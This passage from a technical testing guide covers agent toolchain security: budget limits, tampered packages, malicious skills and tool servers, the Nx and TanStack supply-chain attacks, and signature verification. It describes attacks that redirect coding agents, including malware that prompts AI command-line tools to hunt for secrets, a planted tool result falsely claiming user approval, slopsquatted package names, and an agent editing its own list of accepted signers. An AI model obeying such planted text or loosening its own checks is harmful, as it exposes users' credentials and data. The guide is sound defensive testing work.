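Li and colleagues describe the same conflict. Strict limits cut off legitimate long reasoning, while loose ones allow an attack that adds a little to each step. They give no measurements of how often either happens, so the tester has to measure it on the user's own work. The test set should include the longest tasks the user runs, such as a large migration or a repair with a slow test suite. The tester runs each task with the limits on and off, and records how many tasks the limits stopped and how much of the budget the others used. If the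 limits stop none of 20 independent tasks, the rate of false interruptions could still be as high as about 14%.

How a limit stops the task matters as much as how often it does. A limit that ends the agent halfway through an edit can leave code that neither compiles nor matches the original. The runtime should finish or undo the current change, end the agent's processes and save a short record of what remains. The tester can trigger the limit at several points in the bug-fix task and check each time whether the developer can continue from the saved state.

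A warning before the limit also helps. At 70% of the budget, for instance, the runtime could show how much the task has used and ask the user whether to extend the budget. The extension should have a fixed size, and the request should come from outside the agent so that hostile text can't reword it or approve it for the user. The tester can check this by inserting into a tool result the false statement that the user has already approved an extension.

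## Testing the response to tampered packages, skills and tool servers

The malicious skills and tool servers in the previous section could waste tokens only because the agent had already loaded them. A tester can examine the loading step by giving the toolchain an altered package, skill or tool server and recording how far it gets.

### What the toolchain loads

| Item | Who can change it | When it takes effect |
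|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The vendor, or anyone who controls its build or update channel | At every start; some updates install themselves |
| Packages | Their publishers, and the publishers of everything they depend on | During installation, and whenever a program loads them |
| Container images | The publisher, who can attach an old label to new contents | When the sandbox starts |
| Model files | The publisher or the hosting account | When the model loads; some older formats can run code then |
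| Skills | The publisher, the owner of the source repository, sometimes the agent | When the agent reads the instructions or runs a script |
| Local tool servers | Their publishers, and the publishers of their dependencies | From the start of a session until it ends |
| Remote tool servers | The operator, at any time | At every call |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever controls the server | When the agent connects and copies them into the prompt |

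The agent is in this table because it can write a skill and then use it. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, treats this as a separate attack, since a model error or hostile text could produce a harmful skill without an outside publisher. Skills can also take effect earlier than a user expects. Zhang and colleagues point out that vetting a skill doesn't help if the loader runs its setup hook before the permission gate.

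### Routes of tampering

An attacker can register a package whose name differs from a popular package's by a character or two and wait for users to mistype it. If a company uses an internal package, the attacker can publish another under the same name on a public registry, and some installers will fetch the public one instead.

A stolen publisher account is harder to notice because the name is correct. The same is true of a compromised build, in which the source code looks clean but the published file does not match it. A valid signature doesn't rule out hidden code in either case.

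Installation scripts let an attacker run code before anyone uses the package. Skills can do much the same by listing a false prerequisite. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé sorted 82 hidden malicious skills by their main goal in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) and counted 34 as malicious installers. One skill posed as a coding agent and told users to download a "driver package", which ran with their full permissions before they had given the agent any command.

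An item can also change after the user has approved it. Under Metere's rule, any changed skill is a new artefact and needs checking again.

### When the agent chooses the dependency

When a library is missing, an agent may install a package seconds after the model outputs its name, skipping checks a developer might make, such as reading the documentation or noticing that the package has no other users.

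Models sometimes invent package names. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone collects these names by questioning a model, registers one and waits for a user or agent to install it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one registration could reach customers of several providers.

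These figures come from the November 2026 revision, which checked every name against the live registries. Earlier versions reported rates of 4.62–6.10% and 127 shared names, partly because they counted correct code as wrong when a package's name differed from the name a program uses to load it.

Spracklen and colleagues found that older commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the package names they gave, and older open models 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in Churilov's test, had a rate of 4.80%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models. But the test didn't cover the small, compressed models that many people run on laptops, or agents, which might search the registry before choosing a name. A tester should therefore measure the model and agent that the user runs together.

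Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names became real packages within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

The coding agent in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) checks each package name before accepting the model's answer. If a name looks invented, the agent queries the model again with more randomness, and eventually passes the question to another model. This kind of check works while the name is unregistered. Once an attacker registers the name, a check only for whether the package exists will let the malicious package through, so the toolchain also needs to check the package's age, publisher and use.

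*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies malicious skills that steer an agent towards a particular dependency. Such a skill may contain no harmful code of its own, so a sandbox might record only an ordinary installation. The tester therefore has to examine the package as well.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a widely used tool for building software. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account (Strumpflohner, 2025), reports that the attackers had exploited a flaw in an automated GitHub workflow to steal the team's publishing token. They uploaded the files directly to npm, as Socket reports in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. The source repository was unchanged, so someone who reviewed only the source would not have found the malicious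 code.

The malicious code ran from an installation script on Linux and macOS. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) lists the malware's targets as cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys, files containing secrets, and login tokens for GitHub and npm. If the victim had command-line tools for Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q, the malware prompted those tools to search for sensitive files. It then uploaded what it found to new public repositories in the victim's own GitHub account. Snyk calls this "likely one of the first documented cases" of malware using AI assistants in this way.

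GitHub disabled the repositories the next morning, but the data had been public for about eight hours. In a second wave on 28 and 29 August, more than 5,500 private repositories belonging to over 400 users and organisations became public. INCIBE lists the compromise as CVE-2025-10894, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10.

A network allowlist might not have stopped the theft, because the stolen data went to GitHub, which many coding agents need to access. Keeping the GitHub token out of reach of the installation script would have helped more.

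A tester can safely check the part of the attack that uses AI tools. The tester puts a stand-in program, named after an installed agent, on the simulated computer and has an inert installation script try to start it. The stand-in only records that something called it. If the record appears, a malicious package could have started the real agent, with whatever files and credentials that agent can use.

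The Nx team now requires manual approval for every release and publishes through npm's Trusted Publishers system. The attack on Nx was one of three that together compromised more than 500 npm packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025).

### Malicious skills in public registries

Zhang and colleagues cite another source's count of over 300 malicious skills on repositories such as ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills.

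The best-confirmed figures come from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which crawl public code repositories for skills and do not vet them. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from these registries and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate in a container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic, system calls and file changes. At least one warning sign appeared for 762 skills, which two of the researchers then reviewed by hand.

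The researchers confirmed 157 as malicious. One claimed to be a calculator but gave the attacker remote control of the computer. A single attacker had published 54.1% of them, mostly by imitating known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The confirmed skills amount to about 16 in every 10,000. The true share is probably higher, because skills that matched no suspicious pattern were never run in the container, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds.

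*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) reports a far higher figure for OpenClaw's registry, where its classifier labelled 4,397 of 49,943 skills (8.8%) malicious. Nobody confirmed these labels by running the skills, and the paper's human validation did not cover judgements of intent. The flagged skills are therefore better treated as candidates for review than as a measure of how common malicious skills are.

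### A safe test with altered items

The tester sets up a private registry without an internet connection and makes it the only one the test machine can reach. The registry holds ordinary packages for the agent's work and altered ones the tester has written. Each altered package only saves random values in a permitted folder, one from its installation script and a different one from its main code, so the tester can tell which ran.

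In the bug-fix example, the altered items could include:

- a package whose name is one letter away from the missing library's;
- a package under a name that the agent's model has invented in trial runs;
- a new version of the genuine library, as if someone had stolen the publisher's account;
- a file with different contents under an existing version number;
- a skill that changes by one line after the user has approved it;
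- a tool server that sends a new description in the second session.

The invented names must stay in the private registry, or the test could repeat the Mythos 5 incident on PyPI.

For each item, the tester records five outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence for a package | Equivalent for a skill or tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The registry's log shows a lookup of the name | The agent looks up the skill or contacts the server |
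| Downloaded | The log shows a complete transfer of the altered file | The changed text or file arrives |
| Installed | The altered file is in the project's package folder | The agent lists the skill or tool as available |
| Run | One of the two random values appears | A script leaves its value, or the model follows a harmless instruction in the text |
| Reported | The user sees a warning that names the item | The same |

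These outcomes don't always occur in order. A package can run without being installed, because its installation script can run before the installer discovers an error and abandons the package. If the toolchain downloads an altered file, finds that its digest is wrong and deletes it, the defence has worked, even though a simple log would show a successful download. If the agent never requests the item, the test has not reached the defences.

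The last outcome also needs care, because a toolchain may block an item without telling anyone, and the agent may then try another package. As with refusals, the tester should note whether the warning came from the model or the runtime.

As a control, the tester offers the unaltered version of each item, which should install and run without a warning. As a second control, the tester switches the defences off, and each altered item should then leave its value. Only the tests that depend on the model's choices need many runs.

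The tester changes the skill's instructions, a script and a dependency separately, since a toolchain may check only one of them for changes. The product should require new approval after each change. Docker Sandboxes had a flaw that sent credentials to an altered kit's new destination without new approval.

### What four common defences stop

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Effect on the Nx attack |
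|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file, which records exact versions and usually digests | Unplanned updates and altered files | A bad package that the agent adds itself | Protects a project that installs strictly from an older lock file |
| Delayed adoption of new releases | Malware that others find within the delay | Malware that stays hidden for longer | A delay of one day avoids every malicious version |
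| Disabled installation scripts | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when a program loads the package | Stops the script that started the theft |
| Isolated installation, without secrets or open network access | Theft during installation | Harm when the package later runs elsewhere | The script runs but finds nothing to steal |

The entry for delayed adoption is based on the attack's timing. According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, the attackers published their versions over about two hours, and npm removed them all about two hours after the last one appeared. A delay also holds back security fixes, so the user needs a way to make exceptions.

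Lock files are weaker when an agent maintains them. The lock file is in the workspace, and an agent that adds a package will normally update it too. The tester should check whether the developer sees the new entry before the package runs, since seeing it afterwards in a list of changed files is too late.

Disabling scripts breaks some legitimate packages that need to compile components during installation. It may also not cover every package manager the agent can use. For example, a Python package distributed as source code can run its own build code, so the tester should repeat the test with each package manager on the machine.

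In the bug-fix example, the test suite loads the new library moments after installation, so disabling install scripts would delay a malicious package by perhaps a minute. Isolation protects the user for longer if the tests run in the same restricted environment as the installation.

### What scanners detect and miss

Most skill scanners read a skill without running it. For a skill s, Wu and colleagues compare the set of capabilities in its description, D(s), with the set in its code and instructions, A(s). Both sets are drawn from a fixed list of 29 capabilities. A(s) − D(s) contains undeclared capabilities, and D(s) − A(s) contains declared ones that the skill never uses. If a weather skill declares only network access but also reads stored passwords, reading passwords is in A(s) − D(s).

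At least 80% of the skills in OpenClaw's registry had some mismatch, so a mismatch alone is a poor sign of malice. The classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversights such as poor documentation. The kind of mismatch was more informative, as the classifier judged 96% of undeclared attempts to control the agent's instructions hostile, compared with 10% of undeclared file access.

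The researchers also built a detector in which a model judges each skill using this comparison, and fixed rules can override a verdict of "safe". In a test on 906 skills, it found 93% of the malicious ones, and 97% of the skills it flagged were malicious. But the researchers had generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, using published attack methods. The detector found 28 of the 44 real ones, or 64%, which is a better guide to how well it would work for a user. That was twice as many as the same model found without the comparison.

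This kind of scanner can't inspect code that a skill assembles or downloads while running. This one also doesn't check where data is sent, so it can't distinguish a request to the skill's own service from a request to an attacker.

### What behavioural tests add

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) runs the skill and looks for harm the skill causes. It first works out what the advertised task requires, then searches the skill's files for anything that might go beyond those requirements. For each suspicion, it prepares an ordinary environment and a copy with one added decoy, such as a fake credential. It then runs the same task in each environment with and without the skill, four runs in all.

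Anything that also happens without the skill comes from the agent or the task, so SkillSentry excludes it. It counts other effects only if they were completed, can be traced to the skill's files and aren't needed for the task. The verdict is "unsafe", "no verified violation" or, if a test could not reach the suspected behaviour, "unresolved".

One skill, according to its own files, deleted temporary files only after the user confirmed. A scanner that relied on a model's reading of those files had accepted this as true. When SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and gave no confirmation, the skill deleted them anyway. The test proves that the safeguard was missing, but the author could have been careless rather than malicious.

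The table compares SkillSentry with three of the seven scanner set-ups in the paper. The middle columns show results on the public benchmark SkillTrustBench, and the last column shows results on malicious skills disguised by a technique called POISE.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged | Disguised skills found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, fixed rules | 82.13% | 28.36% | 0% |
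| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 97.03% | 53.68% | 70.37% |
| Skill Vetter, run in OpenClaw | 97.52% | 49.48% | 2.83% |
| SkillSentry | 96.12% | 4.15% | 98.35% |

SkillSentry's developers ran this comparison themselves. Skill Vetter did slightly better than SkillSentry on another benchmark, MalSkillBench, and SkillSentry found only 76% of skills disguised by a different technique.

When few skills are malicious, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If 16 in 10,000 skills are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, SkillSentry would find about 15 of them and also flag about 414 harmless skills, based on its detection and false-alarm rates from SkillTrustBench. Fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. However, each alarm comes with a recorded effect, which should make it quicker to check than a suspicious line of code.

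A version of SkillSentry that ran skills without first reading their files detected only 8% of the malicious skills on one benchmark and 4% on the other, because ordinary tasks rarely met the conditions that triggered the harmful behaviour. Most results in this part of the paper are multiples of 2% or 4%, which suggests small samples, but the drop in detection is too large to be chance. An uneventful trial run is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe, as *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) also warns.

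In a sample of 200 skills, the full method took about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens per skill, compared with about 3,100 tokens for Skill Vetter. A user who installs a few skills a month could run the full method on each one, while a registry might reserve it for skills flagged by a scanner that uses fewer tokens.

Tool servers need a longer test because the same process may handle every call in a session. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-recognition tool that did its job but kept documents from earlier calls and added them to later requests to the recognition service it was allowed to use. The researchers generated 91 malicious variants of their tools. A network allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's address but none of the 20 that used a permitted address.

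To test for this, the tester replaces the permitted service with a recording copy, gives the tool a document containing a canary, and then asks it to process a different document. The canary should not appear in the request the tool sends for the second document. Starting a fresh process for every call prevents this leak, but not when a single call gives the tool two documents and only one should leave the machine, so the tester should try that case too.

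## Verifying signed artefacts and testing the verifier

A lock file can reveal a change to a package that a project already uses. When an agent adds a new package or skill, the toolchain has no earlier digest to compare it with, so it needs evidence from the publisher. A signature provides that evidence if a program called a verifier checks it properly before the agent loads anything. A tester can examine the verifier like any other security control.

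### Six steps from download to loading

Suppose the developer in the bug-fix example wants a skill that helps the agent run tests. The skill is a folder with an instruction file and a script. Its publisher has signed the contents, and the service that built the skill has issued a provenance attestation, a signed statement of how and where it built the skill and from what source. The verifier should work through six steps and refuse the skill if any step fails.

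1. Compute the digests. The verifier runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. For a folder, the publisher signs a list of file names and digests. Joining the files together and hashing the result isn't enough, because moving text from the end of one file to the start of the next would leave that digest unchanged.
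2. Check the signature. Using the public key, the verifier confirms that the holder of the matching private key signed this list.
3. Check the signer. Anyone can create a key and make a valid signature, so the verifier compares the signer with a list of accepted signers that the user or an employer set up beforehand.
4. Check the transparency log. The verifier confirms that a public log contains the signature. The log doesn't stop a thief from signing with a stolen identity, but the publisher can find the entry and raise the alarm.
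5. Check the provenance attestation against policy. The verifier first confirms that the attestation refers to the same digest. It then compares the source repository, build service and build instructions with the expected ones.
6. Load exactly the bytes that passed. The verifier hands over a copy that no other process can change. If it hands over only a file name, another process could replace the file before the agent opens it.

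#### The systems behind the steps

Ordinary signing requires a publisher to protect a private key for years. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account, which can belong to a person or an automated build. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to the account and expires within minutes, and a transparency log records the signature. Because the certificate has usually expired by the time someone checks the signature, the verifier also relies on the log to confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

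in-toto defines the form of the signed statement. Each statement has a subject, which gives an artefact's name and digest, and a predicate, which makes a claim about it. As Gan and Ghodsi explain in *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore wraps this statement in an envelope with the signature, and wraps the envelope in a bundle with the certificate or public key.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what provenance, a statement about a build, should contain and grades the service that ran the build. Build Level 1 requires provenance to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent the build's own commands from accessing its signing key.

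A signature on last year's release remains valid even if the release has a known flaw, so verifying the signature does not show that the version is current. The Update Framework (TUF) addresses this with signed metadata that lists the current versions and expires after a set time. It also divides authority among several keys, which limits what an attacker can do with one stolen key.

OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, uses the Sigstore format for models, which are often folders of large files. The publisher signs a list of the files' digests. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way. But organisations that download models to run them still have to enforce the signature check manually, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026).

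### Eight tests of one skill

The tester writes versions 4 and 5 of an inert skill and signs both with an accepted test account. As in the tests with altered packages, each copy of the script saves a different random value.

| Case | Expected decision | Reason | Does policy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid version 5 | Load | Every step succeeds | No |
| One byte changed | Refuse | A digest no longer matches the signed list | No |
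| Unsigned | Refuse | Nobody has vouched for the contents | Yes, for skills the user wrote |
| Signed by the wrong identity | Refuse | The signature is valid, but the signer isn't accepted | Only in the choice of signers |
| Version 4, validly signed | Refuse once version 5 is known | Old signatures remain valid | Yes, for a deliberate return to version 4 |
| Unsigned extra file | Refuse | The agent might read or run the file | Yes; the verifier may load the listed files alone |
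| File replaced after checking | Refuse, or load the original bytes | The check applied to different bytes | Either decision is safe |
| Log unavailable | Refuse a new skill unless it comes with proof of logging | Step 4 is incomplete | Yes |

Each faulty case should differ from the valid one in a single respect, and the error message should identify that fault. To test for a wrong identity, for example, the tester signs an otherwise valid skill with a second account. A verifier that had lost its list of accepted signers would still reject every faulty skill in the table, and only the valid case would expose the problem.

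Tests of the rule for accepted signers should also include identities that almost match an accepted one. Another person may hold the same username at a different login service, so the verifier has to check both the name and the service that authenticated it. A rule that accepts any publisher whose name begins with "acme" would also accept "acme-tools", which a stranger could register.

#### Unsigned skills

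An owner can reasonably allow unsigned skills that the developer wrote on the same machine, but not unsigned downloaded ones. If the verifier checks a downloaded skill's signature only when one is present, an attacker can bypass the check by deleting the signature.

Kliukovkin has proposed a verifier for KServe, a platform that serves models on Kubernetes. In strict mode, the model won't start if the signature is missing, or if the verifier crashes or can't reach its source of trusted keys. A warning mode reports the failure but starts the model anyway, which gives operators time to sign their existing models. Kliukovkin says this mode provides no integrity guarantee, so a tester who finds a toolchain in a warning mode should record it as unprotected.

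The verifier might also not be running yet when the agent starts. While working on KServe, Kliukovkin fixed two faults that could let automated tests run against a half-started system. A tester can check for a similar fault by trying to load an unsigned skill in the first second after the agent starts.

#### Old versions

Metere proposes a signed manifest for each skill with a version number that can only increase. Once the agent runtime has accepted version 5, it refuses version 4. A new laptop has no record of version 5, so it would accept version 4. The tester should therefore try the old version both before and after installing the new one. Expiring TUF metadata would also protect the new laptop, provided its clock is right.

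If version 5 is broken and the developer wants version 4 back, they should be able to approve version 4 by its digest without letting in every older release. Pinning a digest is stricter than accepting anything a trusted signer has signed, but somebody has to change the pin at each update.

An attacker can also swap in a different skill from the same publisher. Its bytes and signer are genuine, so Kliukovkin's policy also checks the artefact's name and, where possible, its version.

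#### Extra and replaced files

If someone adds a file that isn't on the signed list, the checks on the listed files still succeed. Refusing the whole folder is the safest response. The verifier could instead copy only the listed files into a clean folder, which helps when a harmless program leaves temporary files behind. Leaving the extra file in place is unsafe even if the verifier ignores it, because the agent may read everything in the folder, and some programming languages look for code in a script's own folder first.

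To test replacement, the tester pauses the toolchain between the check and the load, changes the script, and then lets the toolchain continue. If the toolchain can't be paused, the tester repeats the replacement many times. The replacement's random value should never appear.

The same test is useful after the model server restarts. Kliukovkin's verifier runs once, when a group of containers starts, and doesn't run again if only the server restarts. The server can't write to the model's folder, but another container in the group might be able to.

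#### An unavailable log

A Sigstore bundle can include a signed proof that the public log accepted the signature, and a verifier can check this proof offline. Kliukovkin assumes that verifying a Sigstore identity requires a connection to the log, and offers ordinary keys to clusters without one. The tester should try offline verification with and without the proof.

If there is no proof, the toolchain can reasonably refuse a new skill and keep loading one that passed earlier. It has to identify the earlier skill by digest, since someone could have put different contents under the same name or address. Refusing new skills lets anyone who can block the log prevent new installations. Kliukovkin accepts a similar risk for models, where an attacker who controls the storage can stop a model from starting but can't replace it.

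#### The list of accepted signers

An agent that can edit the list of accepted signers can approve any artefact. Metere therefore recommends locking the list before the runtime reads any skill, model output or network traffic. The tester should try to add a signer from inside the sandbox, using both the shell and the agent's file tools.

### What a valid result proves

If all six steps succeed, the user knows that the artefact has the same bytes the signer approved, that the signature came from the expected account, and that the expected build service reported a particular source and build. The user still doesn't know whether the code is harmless, whether the signer is honest, or whether someone tampered with the source before the build. Kainan and Hershman (2026) add in *Agentic process evidence* that a signature on a statement doesn't show that the statement is true or complete.

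#### Malicious TanStack packages with valid provenance

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of several TanStack packages that together had millions of downloads a week, according to Kurmi (2026) of StepSecurity, a security company that says it detected the attack. SLSA (2026), the project behind the framework, describes how it worked:

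1. The attacker opened a pull request from a fork, which is a separate copy of a repository. This led to the attacker's code running within TanStack's trusted repository.
2. The code altered a store of packages in a shared cache, under the name that TanStack's release workflow would later look for.
3. The release workflow restored the altered store. Code from the store then read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm, which bypassed the workflow's own conditions for publishing.

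The attacker published 84 malicious packages this way, with attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and source reference. Whoever holds the token can act as the workflow, so a verifier that expected TanStack's normal release process would have accepted the packages. The SLSA project's account is more convincing because the project has little reason to exaggerate a failure that involves its own framework.

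npm's Trusted Publishers, which the Nx team adopted after its own compromise, uses short-lived tokens like the one stolen from TanStack. They are still an improvement on long-lived ones, since a thief has to act while a build is running, but they don't help when the attacker's code is part of the build.

Kurmi says the packages had valid attestations for SLSA Build Level 3. The builds probably didn't meet this level, which requires isolation, because one workflow used a shared cache to change another's output. A verifier can't detect such a gap because it normally infers the level from the identity of the build service, which was correct here. StepSecurity similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* that provenance identifies the pipeline but doesn't show whether the pipeline worked as intended.

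The security company Socket also found an optional dependency that pointed to an orphan commit in a TanStack repository, outside the project's normal history. The commit added a package with a script that ran automatically during installation. Checking the main package doesn't cover code it fetches later, so the toolchain has to verify each dependency separately. It could also refuse any dependency from a repository commit instead of the registry.

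In a ninth test, based on this attack, the tester uses an accepted account to sign a harmless skill whose script tries to read a canary outside the workspace. The verifier should load the skill because its signature is valid, and the sandbox should block the read. If the read succeeds, the toolchain may be giving signed artefacts more access than unsigned ones.

A registry can remove a malicious version, but the signature on copies already downloaded remains valid, so the toolchain also needs a list of withdrawn digests. Metere considers withdrawing a signer during a session an open problem, since skills from that signer may already be running. The tester can add a loaded skill's digest to the list and check whether the agent stops using the skill immediately or only after a restart.

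#### A signed tool that leaks data

Aun and colleagues tested several defences against a signed text-recognition tool that adds documents from earlier calls to requests it is allowed to make. They also tested the defences against a cruder tool that sent data straight to a forbidden address. With only signature checks and a fixed publisher key, both tools leaked data in all three trials.

The researchers then tried Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which uses the kernel to limit each tool's files and network destinations. In its strongest configuration, it blocked the crude tool every time. The other tool leaked in every trial under all seven configurations, because its requests went to a permitted service. Restricting destinations cannot prevent this kind of leak, so the result does not indicate a bug in MCPGuard.

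Aun and colleagues propose a different defence, germline execution. The runtime loads the signed tool in a confined process that never receives user data. For each call, it makes one or more copies of the process, gives each copy only the data that its destinations are allowed to receive, and deletes the copies afterwards. Hidden code in the tool still runs, but it has no access to data that it isn't allowed to send.

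The researchers detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs with germline execution. Under the other defences they tested, and a weakened version of their own, disclosures occurred in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool for each call.

One variant, which takes permitted files that the call doesn't need, leaked in every trial under MCPGuard. In the same comparison, the release used to test germline execution sent nothing even without a defence, so the zero recorded for germline execution isn't evidence that it blocked the leak. The researchers tested that variant separately. The prototype runs Python tool servers on Linux. It also depends on someone labelling the data and deciding which destinations may receive each label, which few people do for the files on their laptops.

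### Signatures that cover only part of what runs

#### Unsigned files beside a signed model

A model usually runs with a wrapper, which is code or a template that builds the prompt and processes the reply, and with metadata files that hold settings. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that changes only these files, not the model's weights.

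The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and puts two digests in the metadata. One is computed from the wrapper, and the other from the marker with a secret key. The wrapper changes the model's answer only if both digests match, which makes the attack harder to find by inspecting either file alone. The researchers used harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer.

The study tested 15 models. In the main evaluation of five models, the attacker's change took effect in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence. It still took effect in 75% to 82% of cases when signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper or metadata. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack, provided the verifier also checks who signed it. Otherwise, the attacker could alter the bundle and sign it again.

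The exact rates may be unreliable. A signature on the weights doesn't protect the wrapper, so it isn't clear why partial signing would lower the success rate at all. For each of the five models, the rate with partial signing is also exactly two percentage points above the rate with a metadata scanner, which would be a strange coincidence for two such different defences. The attack is harder to carry out than the rates suggest, because the secret key has to be present on the machine that runs the wrapper. The argument for signing the whole bundle still holds, because an attacker can change an unsigned file without affecting the signature on another.

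Arif and colleagues also propose a filter that compares the wrapper with a trusted digest just before use. The filter ignores changes in whitespace so that reformatting doesn't cause a refusal. Ignoring whitespace would be risky for a wrapper written in Python, where indentation determines which commands a condition controls.

A local agent has many files of this kind, including prompt templates, settings and standing instructions. A tester can find the gaps by changing one character in each file the toolchain loads and recording which changes the verifier detects.

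#### Approval before the bytes arrive

Kubernetes clusters can check a request to start a container before anything runs. Kliukovkin found that the way a container's model is delivered determines whether such a check can cover the model too.

KServe can deliver a model in four ways. In two of them, the model is a container image that Kubernetes downloads. The request can name the image by its digest, so a check on the request can cover the bytes that arrive later, although some current tools need extra configuration. In the other two, a setup program downloads the model after the check has finished. If the request contains only an address, someone could change what is stored there before the download, so only a check during or after the download can cover the bytes.

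The same gap exists on laptops. A user may approve a tool server by name in the agent's settings. If the agent then downloads the latest version at every start, the approval can't cover versions released later.

Kliukovkin also measured the time it takes to compute a digest of the model's files:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a digest | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
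| Compute the digest during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Compute the digest afterwards | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Computing the digest during the download adds almost no time, because a processor core can hash data faster than the disk or network delivers it. Computing it afterwards added 53% to the time for the larger model, which was too big to stay in memory and had to be read from disk again. The toolchain must still block use of the file until the download is complete, since the digest of a partial file can't be compared with the signed one.

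These measurements come from a single machine with local storage and don't include the time to check a signature. Kliukovkin also wrote the proposed verifier, which KServe's developers were still reviewing.

### Checking model weights as they load

A digest computed during the download doesn't reveal later changes to the file on disk. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking a model before every use, and give the example of an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. These checks can be slow. Hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor.

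Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to hash model weights on the graphics processor after they have loaded into its memory. Standard hash functions process a file in sequence because each step depends on the one before, but Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and computes the blocks' digests in parallel. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the digests in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one digest remains. Sentry can also add the blocks' digests together using lattice hashing, which makes the total quick to update when part of the data changes.

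A model's layers are usually scattered across memory. Copying them into one continuous block before hashing takes as much extra memory as the model itself, or 8,623 MB for GPT2-XL. Hashing them in place takes only 54 MB.

With Merkle trees, hashing the layers in place was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing them on the ordinary processor, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, the gain was at most about 30-fold on the main test machine. Signing took about 9 milliseconds with one digest for the whole model and up to 38 milliseconds with a digest for each layer. The largest set of layer digests added only 0.11% to the model's storage.

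Part of the speed-up probably comes from the tree rather than the graphics processor, because the comparison used a sequential hash and an ordinary multi-core processor could also hash blocks in parallel.

Sentry checks the weights close to the point of use, which leaves little opportunity for someone to replace them after the check. But it has other gaps:

- Its digest covers the weights, so the wrapper and settings need their own check.
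- Some older model formats can run code while the file loads, before Sentry has any weights to hash.
- A Merkle tree gives a different digest from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the publisher has to sign the Sentry digest specifically.
- It works only with NVIDIA graphics processors, and it trusts the user's own software.

For most laptop users, it is simpler to compute the digest during the download and then make the file read-only. Sentry is more useful when several people or programs can write to the model storage.

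### Signatures that carry more than origin

An ordinary signature identifies who approved an artefact, but several proposals use signed statements to record more. Metere's manifests list what a skill may do and how thoroughly someone has checked it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) adds a proof that software can check. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a public directory of agents and their declared abilities. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record of how an agent produced a change to a program.

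| Proposal | What exists | What its developers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Signed skill manifests (Metere) | Open-source implementation | Simulated faults and hostile requests |
| Formal checks for skills (Metere) | Open-source implementation | 53 unit tests and a demonstration on a sample skill |
| Agent directory (Muscariello and colleagues) | Specification and reference implementation | The paper presents a design, not an experiment |
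| Records of an agent's work (Kainan and Hershman) | Specification of the components | No results from operation |

#### Declared capabilities and verification levels

Metere argues that a runtime should treat every skill as untrusted code, whoever signed it. The manifest declares capabilities such as reading a folder, connecting to a host or making a payment, and the runtime refuses anything else. It also gives one of four verification levels, which determine when the runtime asks the user for approval:

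| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions that need the user's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All of them |
| Declared | An accepted signer has examined the skill | Those outside the declared capabilities |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with hostile agents | Those outside the declared capabilities |
| Formal | A proof shows that the skill stays within its capabilities | Those outside the declared capabilities |

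The list of accepted signers also includes the highest level each may award. The runtime checks this limit when it loads a skill and can't raise the skill's level during a session.

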